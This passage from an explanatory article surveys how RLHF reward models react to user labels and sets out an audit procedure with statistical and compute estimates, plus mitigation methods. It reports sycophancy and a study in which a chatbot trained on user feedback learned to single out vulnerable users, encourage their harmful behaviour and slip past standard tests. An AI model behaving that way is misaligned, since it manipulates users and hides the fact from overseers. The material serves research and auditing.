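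The same paper reports a mixed result on DiscrimEval. PPO with an ordinary reward model raised the average discrimination score from 0.007 to 0.018 on questions that stated the person's race, gender and age, and lowered it from 0.334 to 0.224 on questions that only implied these attributes. The increase for stated attributes agrees with Demir and colleagues' finding. The decrease shows that reinforcement learning can also reduce a bias that is large in the starting policy.

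Removing one bias from the reward can create another in the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for long responses during GRPO with another Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The responses became shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish this outcome from a successful repair, because the new bias appears only in what the trained policy writes. The paragraphs of commentary that appeared under reward symmetrization may be a similar case.

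### Evidence from sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. The chatbot is usually responding to the user's opinion rather than a demographic label, but in both cases the reward for an answer can depend on what the prompt reveals about the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the reward model picked the best of a policy's responses, giving it more responses to pick from made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The reward model's average preference therefore predicted the direction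 of the change, at least for this kind of selection. A policy also became more sycophantic after PPO training, but that comparison alone doesn't show what caused the increase.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed how often policies followed a user's wrong suggestion, even though every reward model in the study overvalued sycophantic answers compared with a better "gold" standard. This fits the theory, because the reward models gave sycophantic and other answers about the same score, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations, which left training little preference to amplify. For user labels, too, the reward model's preference between answers the policy writes matters more than whether each score is accurate.

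Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, varied the reward more systematically. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO 40 times, using a language model as the judge. They told the judge to reward a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, in half of the runs and its opposite in the other half. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two halves grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000, and it had the same sign for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it, so a developer who rewards an unrelated quality could unintentionally make the policy agree with users more or less often.

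The same study found a larger effect without any training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 existing chatbots tested, by an average of 6.97 points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The test can't show whether the chatbots' reward models were responsible.

Deployed chatbots offer only circumstantial evidence. An April 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

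Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated therapy users. Some users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it treated everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to react to a rare user label, but it isn't evidence that real reward models treat these users differently, because the researchers built that difference into the ratings.

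## Where an audit would fit in an RLHF pipeline

The standard tests that Williams and colleagues ran on their finished chatbot often failed to detect that it treated vulnerable users differently, so a developer has good reason to look for reactions to user labels earlier, starting with the preference data. No established standard exists for such an audit. The closest published protocol, the statistical tests of Zang and colleagues, covers noise and style but not user labels. The procedure below arranges methods from separate studies in the order a developer could use them, and no published study has tried it as a whole.

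### Before training the reward model

The first step is to count how often each label appears in the preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* searched Anthropic's preference data for a long list of demographic terms, kept the 35,567 samples that contained them, and merged similar terms into 60 groups, an average of about 590 samples per group. A search like this overstates how often the data describe users, because many of the terms refer to someone else, such as a public figure. The tester should read a sample of the matches and estimate how many describe the user, because the reward model has to extrapolate more when there are fewer of them.

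The tester should also write and classify the test prompts at this stage, before any results can influence the classification. Demir and colleagues had one language model identify the person a prompt was about and write two versions of the prompt. A second model checked that both versions read naturally and had an answer, then classified the pair. They kept all versions of a source prompt together, in either the training data or the test data. An audit needs the same precaution, or the reward model may train on near-copies of the test prompts.

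For some labels, one class per prompt is too coarse. If an anxious student asks a factual question, the reward model may reasonably score a warmer tone higher, but its preference for the correct answer should not weaken. The tester can classify the pair as dependent for tone and invariant for correctness.

### After training the reward model

The next step is to run the label swaps on several responses to each prompt. One convenient design uses four responses, with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one each written in a warm and a brisk version. In an invented example, a reward model scores them as follows.

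| | Neutral sentence | "I am a woman." |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, warm | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Correct, brisk | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, warm | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, brisk | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| *Margin for correctness* | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| *Margin for warmth* | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The correctness margin is the average score of the two correct answers minus that of the two wrong ones, and the warmth margin is calculated the same way. With the label, the correctness margin falls by 0.4 and the warmth margin rises by 0.4. Prompt offsets cancel in both margins.

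The neutral sentence should match the label in length and position to control for the effect of added text. A few paraphrased prompts can provide a baseline for how much ordinary rewording changes the reward score.

### How many prompts and how much computing

Suppose the tester has divided each reward model's preference shifts by its typical margin, and the results vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval around the average shift over *n* prompts is then

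$$\pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 384 prompts the interval is ±0.05. Halving it would take four times as many prompts.

The prompts have to be independent. If the 384 prompts were 96 questions in four versions each, and the shifts for versions of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 154 independent prompts, and the interval would widen to ±0.08.

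An audit with 400 prompts, four responses, seven label conditions (the neutral sentence and six labels) and five reward models needs

$$400 \times 4 \times 7 \times 5 = 56{,}000$$

scores, each of which takes one pass through a reward model. Adding one paraphrase of every prompt doubles the total. This is cheap compared with training. At 500 tokens per input, the 56,000 passes process 28 million tokens, which a single modern GPU can do in a few hours with a model of 8 billion parameters. Each GRPO run by Demir and colleagues took about 30 hours on three GPUs.

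Six labels and five models give thirty tests for each kind of preference shift. At the 5% level, they would produce 1.5 false alarms on average even if no model reacted to any label. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.17%. At that level, an interval of ±0.05 requires nearly 1,000 prompts instead of 384. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when several labels have real effects, but its threshold for the smallest p-value is also 0.17%.

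That limit also affects how the tester calculates the *p*-values. In Zang and colleagues' method, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of random versions of the data. With 500 random versions, the *p*-value can't fall below 0.2%, so a single real reaction couldn't pass on its own, however large it was. The tester needs at least 599 random versions to make that possible.

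### Before choosing a reward model

The interval of ±0.05 applies to only one trained reward model. Suppose the average shifts of five retrained models have a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the average over all possible training runs is then about ±0.25, or ±0.13 with twelve models.

A tester with enough compute for twelve reward models could train them on two base models and two separate halves of the preference data, with three seeds for each combination. Comparing the six models on one base with the six on the other shows how much the base model matters, and comparing the six trained on each half of the data shows how much the data matters. The variation among the three seeds in each combination shows how much the results differ when both are fixed. Scoring with all twelve models takes 134,400 forward passes.

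A model picked for having the smallest shifts on invariant pairs may ignore labels altogether, so the tester should check that it still adapts on dependent pairs. It may also have come out best partly by luck, in which case its measured shifts will understate its true shifts. Retesting it on prompts that weren't used to pick it gives a fairer estimate.

### During and after reinforcement learning

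During training, the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the original audit, and the reward model may react differently to them. The tester should repeat the label swaps on new answers at regular checkpoints. For 100 invariant pairs, the policy could write four answers to each of the two prompts, and the reward model could score every answer under both prompts, after a word swap where necessary. That takes 1,600 scores per checkpoint. If the scores increasingly favor answers written for the user's own group, the policy may be learning to tailor its answers to the label.

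Scoring these answers with the other reward models from the previous stage would also help, because the policy was not trained against them. If only the reward model used to train the policy prefers the tailored answers, a likely cause is an accident of that model's own training.

Once training ends, the audit should examine the policy's open-ended answers, because multiple-choice tests missed much of the bias that Demir and colleagues found. They sampled four answers per prompt and took the median grade of three AI judges. The same method would require 3,200 answers and 9,600 grades for 400 pairs of prompts. They asked each judge to imagine the counterpart, but showing it both answers, with the labels hidden where possible, would be more direct.

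Dependent pairs need a different test. Under Demir and colleagues' rule, a judge could give an answer more than half marks for using the label only by naming a specific claim or recommendation that made it better than an answer that ignored the label. Repeating the label or changing the pronouns didn't count.

### From a result to an action

| Finding | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
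| Scores change with the label, but preferences among responses don't | Prompt offset | Accept it if GRPO trains the policy. Subtract each prompt's average before comparing scores between prompts. |
| On invariant pairs, models that differ only in seed shift in opposite directions | The preference data don't determine the reaction | Retrain with several seeds and average the scores, or augment the data. |
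| On invariant pairs, the direction depends on the base model or the data | The developers' choice of base model or data determines the reaction | Augment the data, then test again with both choices. |
| On invariant pairs, all the models shift the same way | Shared bias | Augment the data or constrain the reward model. New seeds won't help. |
| On dependent pairs, the models shift towards what the user needs | Justified adaptation | Accept it, and check that later repairs don't remove it. |
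| The models conflict on agnostic pairs, or reviewers disagree about the class | No agreed right answer | Send the pairs to human review. |
| The reward model passes, but the policy treats the groups differently | Pretraining or another part of the training | Train a comparison policy with the label deleted from the reward model's input. |

Retraining with one new seed just replaces one accidental reaction to user labels with another. Averaging the scores of five models on a common scale cuts the standard deviation of the seed-dependent part of the reaction by more than half, but does not change the part that all five share.

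Data augmentation has some support from Kumar and colleagues, who used it to nearly eliminate the preferences between gender and racial sentences. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a more targeted version, which generates counterfactual examples for specific attributes so that the reward model can separate the causes of quality from features that only correlate with it.

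Developers can also edit a finished reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns how to reduce a model's dependence on each of several attributes, then selects which of those edits to apply to each new dataset. It improved the results of five reward models on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The attributes were features of the response, so the method's effect on user labels is unknown. Reusable edits would suit user labels well because a developer could apply an edit for gender to cooking questions but not to health questions.

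### Constraining the reward model

Choi and colleagues add a fairness constraint to reward training. For each demographic group *i*, they calculate *q<sub>i</sub>*, the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. They then solve

$$\min_{r}\; \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \mathcal{L}(r) + \sum_{i \geq 2} \lambda_i \big(|q_1 - q_i| - \gamma_i\big)$$

Here 𝓛 is the Bradley-Terry loss and γ<sub>i</sub> is the largest acceptable gap between group *i* and a reference group. The algorithm raises the penalty weight λ<sub>i</sub> while the gap exceeds γ<sub>i</sub>. Comparing every group to one reference group saves computation, because nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36.

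Another version of the constraint, which they call counterfactual fairness, applies the same rule separately at each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. Despite the name, it compares only group averages. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on a cooking question and 0.6 on a money question when the user is a man, but 0.6 and 0.9 when the user is a woman. Both groups average 0.75, so the model satisfies the constraint, even though swapping the label changes each probability by 0.3.

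The experiments also leave it unclear how much the constraint itself reduces bias. With a small Gemma model, the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under the first version of the constraint and to 10.6 under the counterfactual version, with little change in accuracy. But the 14.7 came from the original language model, not from a reward model trained on the same data without the constraint.

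Choi and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can raise a policy's unfairness by at most √(2*D*), where *D* is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. This limit is 0.2 at a divergence of 0.02 and 1 at a divergence of 0.5. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the result guarantees nothing once the divergence reaches 0.5.

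*Beyond Reward Hacking* uses a different penalty, which it calls causal regularisation. It sorts the training samples into groups by the demographic terms they contain and penalises differences between the groups' score distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

*P<sub>m</sub>* is the distribution of scores in group *m*. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the function whose average differs most between them.

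The paper notes that matching distributions is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose answers A and B score 1 and 2 for a man, and 2 and 1 for a woman. Both distributions consist of a 1 and a 2, so the penalty is zero even though the ranking has reversed. A conditional version of the penalty compares the preferred and rejected answers separately. If people preferred A for both users, this version would detect the reversal, but opposite reactions to different questions could still cancel out.

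Both penalties lowered the average discrimination score on DiscrimEval after PPO, from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the original penalty. But for questions that only implied the person's gender, the conditional penalty raised the score from 0.181 to 0.264. A developer who uses either method should therefore repeat the label swaps afterwards.

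### Treating small differences as ties

A third approach rounds the reward model's scores without changing the model. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) that reward models are oversensitive, in that they give different scores to equally good answers. When the prompt asked for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, a Skywork model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, though both had won titles. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

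The method scores each response four times, with a random 2% of the network switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses whose scores are probably within a chosen distance Δ of each other. Every response in a group gets the same whole-number reward, based on the group's rank.

On a benchmark with several right answers per question, rounding the rewards raised the share of equally good pairs that the Skywork model treated as ties from 42% to 53%. The share of unequal pairs it ranked correctly fell from 99% to 97%. For GRM, another reward model, the share of ties recognized rose from 41% to 79%, but the share of correct rankings fell from 97% to 83%. In GRPO training, rounded rewards beat the raw ones by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never significantly worse. Training took about 15% longer.

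Viswanathan and colleagues did not test user labels, but their method addresses a weakness of GRPO, which turns even a tiny margin into a full-strength training signal. If a label reverses a preference by a trivial amount, rounding can turn the reversal into a tie, and the policy learns nothing from it. But the cut-off can also magnify a label's effect. With a cut-off of 0.5, a label that moves a margin from 0.45 to 0.55 turns a tie into a clear preference. And if a label shrinks all the margins, more answers tie, so the policy gets less guidance on how to help users with that label.

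Rounding also can't correct a large bias. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models partly on preferences for hedging words such as "possibly". Rounding reduced the policy's overuse of such words but didn't eliminate it.

### Whether penalising disagreement makes answers generic

A developer might try to suppress arbitrary reactions by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from an ensemble's average score. This could help on invariant pairs, but it might also train the policy to give generic answers to users with uncommon labels.

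In an invented example, an ensemble gives a generic answer a mean score of 1.0, with a variance of 0.1 among its members. It gives a tailored answer a higher mean, 1.4, with a variance of 0.2 for a common kind of user, whom the preference data cover well, and 1.0 for a rare kind. If half the variance is subtracted from the mean as a penalty, the generic answer scores 0.95, while the tailored answer scores 1.3 for the common kind of user and 0.9 for the rare kind.

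| | Generic answer | Tailored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common kind of user | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Rare kind of user | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The policy would learn to tailor its answers only for common users, even though the ensemble's average favours tailoring for rare users too. The penalty would cause the policy to treat the two groups differently because they have different amounts of data.

No published experiment appears to have tested this with user labels. The effect depends on whether reward models disagree more about tailored answers. A tester can measure that disagreement on dependent pairs before reinforcement learning begins. The effect may not harm every user, since the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often preferred answers that ignored their stored memories.

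If the variance is higher, the developer could apply the penalty only to prompts classed as invariant. That reduces the risk but may not remove it, since the transformed method of Demir and colleagues hurt performance on dependent questions even when they restricted it in this way.

### Who decides which pairs are invariant

Every stage of the audit relies on the classification, and a few mistakes can change the result. If 20 of 400 pairs classified as invariant are actually dependent, and each has a justified shift of 1, they add 0.05 to the average, which is as large as the margin of error the audit was designed for.

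Demir and colleagues set defaults to make the judgments more consistent. Positively framed requests count as invariant unless there is a reason to class them otherwise, a dependent label requires citing the specific content that should differ, and unclear cases are labelled agnostic. For the pairs built from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, this produced 881 invariant, 87 dependent and 176 agnostic pairs. Other reviewers might well draw the boundary elsewhere for these pairs.

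They plan to release the pairs but not the evaluation rubrics or data splits, because they don't want to present their judgments as ground truth. Choi and colleagues leave a similar decision to the developer, who has to say which attributes are sensitive and which may affect the answer. In their example, an educational chatbot may adapt to a student's age but not to their gender.

The developer has an interest in the outcome, so it shouldn't make these decisions alone. Subject experts and members of the affected groups could reasonably classify the pairs separately, without knowing the reward model's scores. Only pairs they agree are invariant would count as such in the main test, and disputed pairs would go to human review.

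The tester can also check whether the conclusion depends on how the disputed pairs are classified. Demir and colleagues graded answers to agnostic pairs twice, once by the standard for invariant pairs and once by the standard for dependent ones. Under both standards, policies trained with their remedies scored higher than those trained with ordinary GRPO.

### What laboratories publish

Public documents describe tests of finished chatbots in more detail than tests of the reward models that trained them. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), for example, OpenAI researchers used a language model to compare a chatbot's responses and look for harmful stereotypes, according to Demir and colleagues.

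NVIDIA reports more about bias for a finished model than for a reward model. The model card for its *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* lists "None" both for measures taken against unwanted bias and for the participation of adversely affected groups in design and testing. The card for Nemotron-3-Super, a finished model, names BBQ as the bias metric and physical appearance as the category with the worst performance, and lists RLHF among the measures against bias. RLHF may well have helped, but a good BBQ result is weak evidence of that, since BBQ did not detect the bias that Demir and colleagues found after ordinary GRPO.

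OpenAI has published an investigation of a reward signal, though not of how the signal reacts to users. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins too often, especially when users chose a "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs with and without the creature words, and found that one reward signal scored outputs with those words higher than otherwise similar ones. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. A reaction that a reward model shows under only one user label could likewise spread to other users.

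OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it showed the habit too. An audit before reinforcement learning might have caught the problem sooner, but only if someone had thought to test for creature words, which are harder to anticipate than user labels.

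Demir and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, ran their label swaps on a public Skywork model. They don't say whether Meta has tested the reward models behind its own products. As of early December 2026, there was no known public report of a laboratory running such swaps on the reward model behind its own deployed chatbot. Laboratories may run these tests without publishing them, or may report them in a long system card where they are easy to miss.

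Outside researchers can audit a reward model on their own only if it is public. Abdel Magid and colleagues, at Princeton and Harvard, audited reward models for image generators and found that optimising images for their scores sexualised women disproportionately and reduced demographic diversity. For a private reward model, the developer would have to run the audit or give an outside evaluator access. The developer could still publish the rules for classifying pairs, the average preference shift for each label and the spread across retrained models without releasing the reward model.
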